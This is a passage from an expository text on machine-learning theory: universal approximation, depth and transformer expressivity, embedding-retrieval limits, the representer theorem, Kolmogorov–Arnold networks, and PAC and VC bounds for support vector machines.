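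Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) proved this for continuous S-shaped activation functions. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (1989) allowed any "squashing" function and covered many discontinuous targets, in a weaker sense of closeness. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that the result holds for a continuous activation function *σ* exactly when *σ* is not a polynomial. If *σ* is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, every network of this form computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, however wide it is, so these networks cannot approximate every continuous function.

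*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) illustrates a proof for networks with a single input that works by building bumps. A very large weight turns an S-shaped curve into almost a sudden step. Subtracting a second step that starts a little further along leaves a narrow bump, and the output weight sets its height. A row of these bumps traces the target like a bar chart. If the target's slope never exceeds 1, 50 bars across the interval from 0 to 1 keep the error to about 0.01.

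With several inputs, the same subtraction gives a long ridge instead of a bump, because each unit responds only to one weighted sum. A second hidden layer can fix this if its units respond only where ridges cross. Another option is to keep a single hidden layer and first approximate the target by a sum of waves. Each wave varies in only one direction, so the single-input argument applies to it.

The universal approximation theorem gives no useful width. Fifty bars along each of ten inputs would mean 50¹⁰ cells, or roughly 100 quadrillion. The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights and does not involve data. A class of networks that can approximate every continuous function can also fit pure noise, so universality is no reason to expect good predictions on new cases.

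Hornik and colleagues drew one practical lesson, that a failed application must be due to poor training, too few units or a target that the inputs do not determine. This checklist is helpful but rules out very little. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe the theorem as the mathematical assurance that preceded ChatGPT by about 33 years, and compare the interval with the forty years between Einstein's *E* = *mc*² and the atomic bomb. The comparison gives the theorem too much credit, because polynomials have a similar guarantee and nobody has used them to build a chatbot. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, as Augustine (2024) recounts in *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems*.

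*Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) shows even more clearly how little universal approximation requires. With two hidden layers and a specially built activation function, a network with *d* inputs needs only 3*d* + 2 units, whatever the accuracy. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, that is 2,354 units. With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, greater accuracy does require more units, but many textbooks wrongly imply that this is always true.

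The trick is easiest to follow with one input. Polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate every continuous function on an interval, and they can be put in an infinite list. Ismailov builds a smooth activation function that traces the first polynomial on one stretch of the number line, the second on another, and so on. To approximate a target, a single unit only has to shift its input to the stretch with a suitable polynomial. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which rewrites functions of many inputs using functions of one, extends the idea to *d* inputs. The network in effect already contains all the approximations, but the shift needed to select one may be extremely large. Minsky and Papert had warned of a similar problem in 1969, noting that some perceptrons need weights with too wide a range for any simple analogue device to store.

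### Barron's rate

In 1993, Andrew Barron proved a more informative result about network size. He treated a function as a mixture of waves and measured its roughness by *C*, the sum of the waves' frequencies weighted by their strengths. If *C* is finite, some network with *n* S-shaped units approximates the function with a mean squared error of at most (2*rC*)²/*n* on a ball of radius *r*. Doubling the number of units halves this limit, whatever the number of inputs.

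The proof uses random sampling, as an opinion poll does. A function with finite *C* is an average over infinitely many possible units. The average of *n* units drawn at random approximates it with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so a network of *n* units with an error that small exists.

Barron also proved that methods which combine *n* functions chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of polynomials, cannot match this. Their worst squared error over the same class falls no faster than *n*^(−2/*d*). With 20 inputs, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as many functions. Units that adapt to the target therefore have an advantage, which is a better argument for neural networks than universality. However, *C* can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the theorem does not show that gradient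 descent finds the good units. Engineers were already training networks on data with many inputs by 1993, so Barron's result supported an existing choice.

### Depth

Neither result gives a reason to use more than one hidden layer. Matus Telgarsky gave one in 2015 and 2016 by constructing a function that deep networks can represent with far fewer units than shallow ones. His construction uses the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as *x* reaches 1. Two ReLU (rectified linear) units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, compute this map as 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − ½).

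Feeding the tent's output into a second tent gives two peaks, because the first output goes from 0 to 1 and back. Each further tent doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten tents therefore give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, using ten layers of two units each, or 20 units in all. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so 1,024 pieces require at least 1,023 units. A network with far fewer pieces also approximates the zigzag poorly, because its straight pieces must span many peaks and miss a large part of each. Telgarsky extended the argument to show that for every *k* there are networks with about *k*³ layers and about *k*³ units that no network with *k* layers and at most 2ᵏ units can approximate well.

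Depth has this effect only if the network is wide enough. Augustine shows that the graph of a ReLU network with one unit per layer has at most two bends, regardless of depth.

Engineers were already building deep networks before Telgarsky's proof. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had eight layers with trainable weights, and leading entries in 2014 had around twenty. An older theorem did have some influence. In 1986 Johan Håstad proved that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun cited circuit results of this kind in 2007 when they argued for deep architectures, while most of the field preferred shallow ones. Håstad's theorem was about logic circuits rather than neural networks, so it served as an analogy that encouraged a minority already inclined to try deep networks.

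The main obstacle to greater depth was training. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher *training* error than one with 20. The deeper network could have represented the same function by copying the 20 layers and letting the other 36 pass their input along unchanged, so training had failed to find a solution at least as good as the shallower network's. The researchers added shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block, which makes "pass it along unchanged" easy to learn. They then trained a network with 152 layers that won that year's ImageNet contest. The argument about representation is too simple to call a theorem, but it led to a new design by showing that the problem lay in training rather than in what the deeper network could represent.

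Depth sometimes helps representation in practice, but Telgarsky's zigzag function is a poor guide to when. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that, in ReLU networks with random starting weights, the number of linear pieces along a line through the input space grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, regardless of depth. In their experiments, training changed this little, so ordinary networks fall far short of the exponential folding that Telgarsky's theorem permits. In 2014, Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones on a speech task, and the shallow networks matched the deep ones' accuracy with a similar number of weights. The deep networks' advantage on that task must therefore have come from how well they learned from the original data. In a 2016 follow-up on images, however, shallow imitators fell well short unless they had several convolutional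 layers.

### Transformers and written steps

Transformers also have a universal approximation theorem. Halverson cites a proof by Yun and colleagues that transformers can approximate any continuous map from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded region. The theorem assumes that the sequence length is fixed and that the network can be as large as the target function requires. Results about how a fixed network handles increasingly long inputs are more informative.

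The best-known result is in William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer reads all its input at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the numbers inside it grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They prove that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates, which work like Rosenblatt's output unit, can then simulate the transformer. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits solve TC⁰.

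Parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer can in principle compute it in one pass. Most theorists believe that some other simple tasks are outside TC⁰, such as working out the final order of five cups after an arbitrarily long list of moves. If they are right, no transformer can do this in one pass. Under a similar conjecture, one pass is also not enough to decide whether two points in a large graph are connected, a task similar to Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem.

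People solve the cup problem by keeping track of the order after each move. A language model can do the same if it writes intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought, because each written word becomes input for another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
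|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| About *n* | Every task that needs only a fixed, finite memory, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows require a small change to how the transformer normalises its internal numbers.

Here too, practice came before theory. More than a year before these proofs, in 2021 and early 2022, researchers at Google reported that models did better on arithmetic and word problems when they wrote out their working. Halverson writes that reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, are "cashing in on exactly this" extra power. The evidence partly supports this. A 2024 review of over 100 papers by Zayne Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic,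 which often need many dependent steps. But a model may also gain because its training data contain worked solutions, and the theorem does not show that training will teach a model to write the right steps.

The limits also concern arbitrarily long inputs, so they do not rule out a 100-layer model tracking 50 moves. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal predicted that, to solve such tracking problems in one pass, a transformer needs a depth proportional only to the logarithm of the input length. In their experiments, the depth at which training succeeded followed this rule closely. Designers can use the rule to plan a model's depth, which the earlier impossibility results did not let them do.

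### One vector for each document

Many search systems use a network to turn each document and each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They score a document by the dot product of its embedding and the query's, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A table can record which documents are relevant to which queries, with a row for each query, a column for each document, and entries of +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The sign rank of this table is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. Orion Weller and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that, to return the relevant documents for every query, the embeddings need at least as many entries as the sign rank minus one. For any fixed embedding length, there are therefore some combinations of relevant documents that the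 system cannot return.

They also built a test set called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short lists of what invented people like, and its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 documents. The single-vector models they tested, some using vectors with 4,096 entries, found less than 20 per cent of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words, found about 94 per cent. A model that stores a separate vector for each word reached about 55 per cent. Extra training on similar examples barely helped the single-vector models.

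The theorem does not explain these scores. Vectors with four entries can return every possible pair of documents, however many documents there are, if the numbers are precise enough. Each document gets its own angle *t* and the vector (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*). A query whose answers have angles *a* and *b* gets the vector (cos *a* + cos *b*, sin *a* + sin *b*, −½ cos(*a* + *b*), −½ sin(*a* + *b*)). For a given query, a document's score is then a constant minus (1 − cos(*t* − *a*))(1 − cos(*t* − *b*)), which is highest only when *t* is *a* or *b*.

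Models with 4,096-entry vectors thus fail on LIMIT because of how they learned to turn text into vectors. Weller and colleagues' own figures support this. When they adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, and extrapolated the results, they estimated that 4,096 entries could handle all pairs from about 250 million documents. That estimate reflects what gradient descent could find, since the four-entry construction works for any number of documents. The theorem matters more when queries can call for large, arbitrary sets of documents. If relevance is random, the vector length needed grows in proportion to the number of documents.

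Single-vector search had been in wide use for about five years by the time of the proof. Many engineers had already paired it with word matching because embeddings often missed rare names and exact terms.

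## Exact representation theorems: the kernel representer theorem and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Universal approximation theorems guarantee only that some network comes close to a target function. Two other theorems give exact formulas, and researchers have turned each into a learning method. The representer theorem gives the form of the best function available to a large family of learning algorithms, and standard software relies on it. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem shows that any continuous function of several inputs can be written using functions of one input. It had little practical effect for decades, and the networks now named after it are less closely based on it than their name suggests.

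### The representer theorem

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. To fit curves, an engineer can expand each input *x* into a longer list of features *φ*(*x*), such as squares and products, and predict with *f*(*x*) = *w*·*φ*(*x*). A thousand inputs give 501,501 features of degree two or less. A kernel is a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that returns the dot product *φ*(*x*)·*φ*(*x*′) without listing the features. For a single number *x*, the kernel (1 + *xx*′)² is the dot product of (1, √2*x*, *x*²) and (1, √2*x*′, *x*′²). The Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, corresponds to infinitely many features.

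Suppose that a learner has *n* training examples and chooses *w* to minimise a loss plus a penalty. The loss depends only on the predictions at the training inputs, and the penalty increases strictly with the length of *w*. Then every minimiser has the form

*f*(*x*) = *α*₁*k*(*x*₁, *x*) + … + *α*ₙ*k*(*x*ₙ, *x*).

The proof splits *w* into *u* + *v*, where *u* is a linear combination of the training feature lists *φ*(*x*₁), …, *φ*(*x*ₙ) and *v* is perpendicular to all of them. At each training input, *v* contributes nothing to the prediction, so it does not affect the loss. By Pythagoras, |*w*|² = |*u*|² + |*v*|², so dropping *v* lowers the penalty unless *v* is zero. The best *w* is therefore a linear combination of the training feature lists, and its dot product with *φ*(*x*) gives the formula.

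George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the representer theorem for squared errors around 1970. In *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (2001), Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola extended it to arbitrary losses and all strictly increasing penalties.

Kernel ridge regression shows what the theorem saves. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus *λ*|*w*|², where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Let *K* be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and *y* the list of training targets. Substituting the formula turns the problem into minimising |*y* − *Kα*|² + *λα*ᵀ*Kα*, and setting the gradient to zero gives

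(*K* + *λI*)*α* = *y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is a set of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, however many features there are. Take two examples with targets 1 and 0, a Gaussian kernel value of 0.5 between them, and *λ* = 0.5. The equations are 1.5*α*₁ + 0.5*α*₂ = 1 and 0.5*α*₁ + 1.5*α*₂ = 0, so *α*₁ = 0.75 and *α*₂ = −0.25. An input halfway between the two has a kernel value of 0.84 with each, so the prediction there is 0.84 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.42. Two coefficients have replaced a search over infinitely many weights.

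The theorem's conditions concern only the algorithm. They do not require i.i.d. data, and an engineer can satisfy them by choosing a suitable loss and penalty, so the program finds the true minimum up to rounding error. The argument fails for some penalties, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the only training example has features (2, 1) and the prediction there must be 2. The weights (1, 0) achieve this with a penalty of 1, but removing the part perpendicular to (2, 1) gives (0.8, 0.4), which has a penalty of 1.2. The theorem also does not show that the predictions will be good on new data, which depends on whether the kernel's inductive bias suits the problem.

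*When is there a representer theorem?* attributes much of the practical success of these methods, including support vector machines, to the smaller number of unknowns. The inventors of support vector machines had derived the same form of solution in a different way in 1992, so the general theorem of 2001 explained and extended a method that already worked.

The exact solution requires a table *K* with *n*² entries, and solving the equations directly takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. With 10,000 examples, the table fills 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes an entry. With a million, it fills 8 terabytes, and the calculation takes a million times as long. Ali Rahimi gave his "alchemy" speech when accepting an award for work on this problem. He and Benjamin Recht had replaced the kernel with a limited number of random features, which is faster but gives up the exact solution.

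### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov refuted him in 1956 and 1957. Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, equals

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) = Σᵢ Φᵢ(Σⱼ *φ*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ)),

where *j* runs over the *d* inputs and *i* runs from 1 to 2*d* + 1. With two inputs there are five outer functions Φ and ten inner functions *φ*, all continuous. The inner functions are the same for every target, and only the outer ones change. Papers on neural networks often state the theorem for all functions, continuous or not, but Ismailov points out that only a later theorem justifies this.

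Some functions have a simple formula of this kind, such as *xy* = ½(*x* + *y*)² − ½(*x*² + *y*²), but the general construction is much stranger. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) gives a simplified version that gives up continuity and interleaves the digits of the inputs. If *x* = 0.52 and *y* = 0.37, one inner function maps *x* to 0.5020 and another maps *y* to 0.0307. Their sum, 0.5327, is a code that contains the digits of both inputs, so a single outer function can recover *x* and *y* and return *f*(*x*, *y*). But nearly equal codes can come from distant inputs. Codes just below 0.5 come from *x* near 0.5 and *y* near 1, while the code 0.5 itself comes from *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0. The outer function must therefore jump from *f*(0.5, 1) to *f*(0.5, 0) at 0.5, however smooth *f* is.

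Kolmogorov avoided such jumps with extra terms. Each inner sum sorts the inputs into small boxes with gaps between them, and the formula is unreliable in the gaps. Shifting the boxes gives 2*d* + 1 arrangements. Any point lies in the gaps of at most *d* of these, so it is inside a box in most of them. Repeating this at finer and finer scales produces inner functions with fractal graphs.

### Irrelevant or relevant?

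In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could serve as a foundation for multilayer networks, because its formula looks like a network with two hidden layers. Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989) that the theorem was irrelevant, and their longer memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989), gives two reasons.

Kolmogorov's formula is a poor basis for a learning network for two reasons. First, its inner functions are too rough. A network needs smooth functions to generalise and to withstand noise, and a computer with finite precision stores rough ones badly. A different formula can't fully fix this, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some continuously differentiable functions of two variables can't be built from sums and continuously differentiable functions of one variable. Second, learning adjusts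 numbers inside units of a fixed form, whereas the formula's outer functions change shape with the target function. Describing them takes at least as many bits as describing the target, so learning them is no easier than learning the target itself. Poggio and Girosi instead started from a penalty on roughness and derived networks that add up bump-shaped functions centred on training examples, much like the representer theorem's solution.

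Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered both objections by replacing equality with approximation. Each of Kolmogorov's rough functions is the limit of a sequence of staircase functions, and a sum of ordinary S-shaped units can approximate a staircase as closely as one likes. Replacing each rough function with a fine enough staircase gives a standard network with two hidden layers and adjustable weights. Cybenko and others had already proved that one hidden layer is enough, but their proofs gave little idea of how to build the network. Kurková's construction also gives the network's size, with *dm*(*m* + 1) units in the first hidden layer and *m*²(*m* + 1)ᵈ in the second, where *d* is the number of inputs and *m* grows as the permitted error shrinks. With *m* = 21, four inputs need about 100 million units in the second layer and ten inputs need more than 10 quadrillion.

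Kurková showed that the theorem has a consequence for networks, but nobody could build a useful network from it. *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (Dzhenzher and Freedman, 2025) reports that the question of how regular the outer functions can be is still partly open.

### Learned curves on every connection

The theorem had little influence on machine learning until *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard kind of network, has weights on its connections and a fixed activation curve in each unit. In a KAN, each connection applies its own curve and each unit only adds the results. The curve is mainly a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at the points of a grid, and gradient-based training adjusts its coefficients. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold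 Networks* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had already based networks on the theorem and used splines as learned activations.

A network that followed the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem exactly would have, for *d* inputs, two layers of one-variable functions with 2*d* + 1 units between them. Liu and colleagues concede that smooth splines in this arrangement cannot approximate every function well, so they allow any width and depth. They know of no version of the theorem that covers the deeper networks.

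Liu and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the target exactly equals some KAN whose curves are all *k* + 1 times continuously differentiable. Replacing each curve with a spline of degree *k* on *G* grid intervals then gives an error of at most *C*/*G*ᵏ⁺¹. For the usual cubic splines, *k* = 3, so doubling *G* cuts this bound by a factor of 16, whatever the number of inputs. The proof uses standard theory to bound each spline's error, then adds up the effects across layers. It does not use the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, whose curves may be too rough to meet the smoothness assumption. The constant *C* may also grow with the number of inputs, a question that Liu and colleagues leave to later work.

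An engineer can check the representer theorem's conditions by reading the code, but the smoothness condition concerns the unknown target function, so in most applications nobody can check it in advance. Like physicists, Liu and colleagues care more about typical cases than worst cases, and they defend the condition by arguing that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine only a few variables at a time. This is a claim about the world, like Goldblum and colleagues' claim that real data are simple, so only experiments can support it.

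Their first experiment used five formulas known to have smooth representations, one of them with 100 inputs. The KANs' error fell almost in proportion to the inverse fourth power of the number of parameters, as predicted, while the MLPs improved more slowly and soon levelled off. For a formula with four inputs, they also tried a KAN with the theorem's shape, two layers with nine middle units, but it did much worse than a narrower KAN with three layers.

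The guarantee covers only approximation error, so a finer grid can still increase test error. In another of their tests, with 1,000 training examples of exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²), a small KAN's test error fell until the grid had about 50 intervals, then rose because the finer splines were overfitting.

### Comparisons on equal terms

A KAN layer with cubic splines on five intervals has about eleven times as many parameters as an MLP layer of the same width, so a fair test must match the total number of parameters. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) matched either parameters or the number of arithmetic operations. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of the two text datasets; results on the other text dataset were mixed. KANs did better on seven of eight symbolic formulas when parameters matched, but the two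 were about equal on these formulas when operations matched.

To find the cause of the exception, Yu and colleagues gave MLPs spline activations, and these MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. On the general datasets they tested this way, giving every connection its own spline made little difference compared with giving splines only to the inputs or outputs. The gain therefore came from the splines and did not require placing them on connections, which is the part of the design closest to the theorem. On images, spline activations barely improved MLPs.

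Yu and colleagues also contradict an early claim that KANs forget less than MLPs when they learn tasks in sequence. Liu and colleagues had tested this on functions of one input. When Yu and colleagues trained both networks on handwritten digits in three batches, KANs ended with zero accuracy on the first two batches at every size tested, while MLPs kept roughly 50 to 75 per cent.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that the size of a KAN must, in general, still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They consider all functions on *d* inputs whose derivatives, up to some fixed order, stay below 1. They first convert a KAN with *P* spline coefficients into an MLP that computes exactly the same function with at most a constant times *P*² parameters. Then they place a smooth bump at each point of a grid with *N* points along each axis, *N*ᵈ in all, and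 include or omit each bump in every combination. A network design that can approximate all these functions can label the grid points in every possible way, so its VC dimension, the largest number of points for which this is possible, is at least *N*ᵈ. But the VC dimension of such MLPs is at most proportional to the square of their parameter count, and therefore to *P*⁴, so *P* must grow at least as fast as *N*^(*d*/4). With *N* = 2 and the constants ignored, 100 inputs need about 34 million coefficients and 200 inputs need about a quadrillion.

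This is a worst-case result, and it excludes the smooth term that the original software adds to each spline. Liu and colleagues had already accepted that no method avoids such growth on so broad a class. The paper is more useful on where KANs' advantage comes from. Ni and colleagues recall that in 2016 Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio, the critic of 1989, proved that MLPs also avoid the growth when the target is composed of functions of a few variables and the network's wiring matches that composition. For four of Liu and colleagues' five formulas, Ni and colleagues built accurate KANs by hand and converted them into MLPs with the same error but more parameters.

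They also trained both kinds of network on sums of curves and varied how many inputs fed into each curve. With one input per curve, which is the form that a KAN's first layer computes, KANs won by a wide margin. With several inputs per curve the advantage shrank sharply, and MLPs often won when parameters were scarce. In the main example, which used squares, KANs came out ahead again at the largest budget. On handwritten digits with their true labels, MLPs did better at every size. With random labels they did better at every size but the smallest, as these accuracies in per cent show:

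| Parameters, at most | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, true labels, test images | 87.5 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| KAN, true labels, test images | 54.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| MLP, random labels, training images | 11.7 | 18.2 | 47.6 | 100.0 |
| KAN, random labels, training images | 12.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 19.4 |

The last two rows measure how easily a network memorises arbitrary labels. Memorising noise is not useful in itself, but these results show that KANs use their parameters much less flexibly on data without a suitable structure.

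Other recent results favour KANs. Gaonkar, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, found them more accurate than MLPs on all four tests and concluded that they also need far less computation. The evidence is thin, since two of the datasets are lists of 15 numbers with their squares or cubes, and a third describes 178 wines. On the wines, the KAN was 98.4 per cent accurate and the MLP 96.3 per cent, but the KAN used more than five times as much computation.

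The evidence for KANs is stronger in physics. *SW-KAN* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which networks with KAN layers solved a range of equations from solid mechanics more accurately than MLPs and converged faster. In 2024, however, Shukla and colleagues found spline KANs less accurate and less efficient than MLPs on their own set of scientific problems, so the advantage depends on the equations. In 2025, Liu, Chatzi and Lai proved that the error of a KAN trained on noisy samples can fall at a rate independent of the number of inputs, again assuming that the target has a smooth representation.

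Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are poorly suited to large image collections. In *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) put learned splines into convolutional networks. These networks did fairly well on handwritten digits, though they were slower than standard networks, and they fell far behind standard networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Dahal and colleagues estimated that trying 24 combinations of settings on ImageNet would take about 1,150 days on one graphics processor.

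Many scientific users use very small KANs. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) uses 20 learned curves, and *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026), a quantum physics study, uses 25. A person can inspect every curve in a network of that size. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this kind of inspection on exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²). After pruning, only three curves remain, and a user who recognises them as a sine, a square and an exponential can recover the formula.

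## PAC bounds before deep learning: support vector machines, boosting and test sets

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with a fine enough grid can fit its training examples closely and still predict new ones badly. This failure comes from estimation error, which theorems about representation do not cover. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory covers it with calculations of how many examples a learner needs before a low training error is good evidence of a low true error. In the 1990s the theory helped to produce support vector machines and boosting, two of the most successful learning methods of the time. The same kind of calculation justifies the test set, which engineers use every day.

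### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible amount of computing time. His learner receives random positive examples of a concept and may also ask an oracle whether given cases belong to it. With high probability, it must produce a rule that never accepts a negative case and misses only a small share of the positive ones. Valiant compared the task to drawing marbles from an urn. After enough draws, any kinds still unseen are probably rare and will seldom come up later. If the urn holds ten kinds, his formula shows that about 2,900 draws are enough, with 99 per cent probability, to find kinds that make up at least 99 per cent of the marbles.

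Later researchers dropped the oracle and allowed errors in both directions. In the standard version now, an algorithm PAC-learns a hypothesis class if, for any data distribution and any *ε* and *δ* above zero, there is a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that it returns a function whose true error is at most *ε*. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/*ε* and 1/*δ*. The basic definition assumes that some function in the class makes no mistakes.

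For a finite class of |*F*| functions, the number of examples follows from a short argument. The learner returns any function that fits all *n* training examples. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds *ε*. A bad function gets one random example right with probability below 1 − *ε*, so it gets *n* independent examples right with probability below (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*εn*). The chance that at least one bad function fits the data is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, |*F*|e^(−*εn*). This is at most *δ* if

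*n* ≥ (ln|*F*| + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*.

For a class of 2²⁰ functions (about a million), an error of 5 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, the formula gives (13.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 370 examples. Doubling the size of the class adds only 14 more.

If no function in the class is perfect, the learner needs more data. With about 3,830 examples, there is again a 99 per cent probability that every one of the million functions has a training error within 5 percentage points of its true error. This guarantee, called uniform convergence, lets the learner pick the function with the lowest training error.

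### VC dimension

The sum over functions is useless for an infinite class, such as all straight lines that divide a plane. But on any finite set of points, many lines produce the same labels. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Lines can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. One hundred points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, but lines can produce fewer than 750,000 of them.

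Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only labellings of 2*n* points matter. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the resulting bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every function in a class of VC dimension *d* satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((*d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln(4/*δ*))/*n*).

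The bound holds for every distribution, provided that the data are i.i.d., but this generality makes it loose. A linear classifier on images of 16 by 16 pixels has a VC dimension of 257. With 7,300 training images, the size of a well-known set of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the square-root term in the bound is 42 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Burges notes that for 10,000 examples the term passes 100 points once *d* exceeds 37 per cent of *n*. Large neural networks far exceed that ratio.

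A classifier with a high VC dimension can still predict well. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, has infinite VC dimension and often works well. The VC dimension is also not simply the number of adjustable parameters. Burges describes a classifier that returns the sign of sin(*αx*), where *α* is the only adjustable parameter, and shows that it can shatter arbitrarily many points.

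### Support vector machines

An engineer can use the bound to choose between classes of functions, a method Vapnik called structural risk minimisation. The engineer arranges the classes in a nested sequence of increasing VC dimension, finds the function with the lowest training error in each, and keeps the one for which training error plus the square-root term is smallest. Even a loose bound might rank the classes correctly, though Burges concedes that only experiments can show whether it does.

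Support vector machines apply this idea to linear separators. When many separators split the training examples perfectly, the algorithm picks the one with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If all the data lie within a ball of radius *R*, separators with a margin of at least *M* have an effective VC dimension of at most about *R*²/*M*², however many features there are. A wide margin therefore serves the same purpose as a small hypothesis class. Maximising the margin means minimising the squared length of the weight vector. This problem is convex, which appealed to researchers who preferred methods with guaranteed convergence.

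Vapnik worked out the separator with the largest margin in 1965. In 1992 he, Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon combined it with kernels, which allow curved boundaries. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) then let some examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, with a penalty set by a constant *C*.

They also used a simpler bound that doesn't involve the VC dimension. The decision boundary depends only on the support vectors, which in the separable case are the training examples nearest to it. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so it still classifies the removed example correctly. Leaving out each example in turn therefore produces at most as many errors as there are support vectors, so the expected true error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples.

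Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial boundaries on the postal digits, with one separator for each digit:

| Degree of polynomial | Features, roughly | Support vectors per separator | Test error, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 33,000 | 127 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1 million | 148 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 165 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 10¹⁴ | 185 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3 |

A five-layer neural network designed for the task had an error of 5.1 per cent. Raising the polynomial degree from 3 to 7 multiplied the number of features by ten billion without increasing the error, which was strong evidence against judging a method by its number of parameters. The support-vector bound was also informative, since it put the error of each separator below 3 per cent and the actual errors were below 1.5 per cent.

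The bound worked less well for choosing settings. It was lowest for degree 2, but degrees 3 to 7 all did slightly better on the test images, by at most ten images out of 2,000. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-Dimension Classifiers*, had said users could set a kernel's parameters by either structural risk minimisation or cross-validation.

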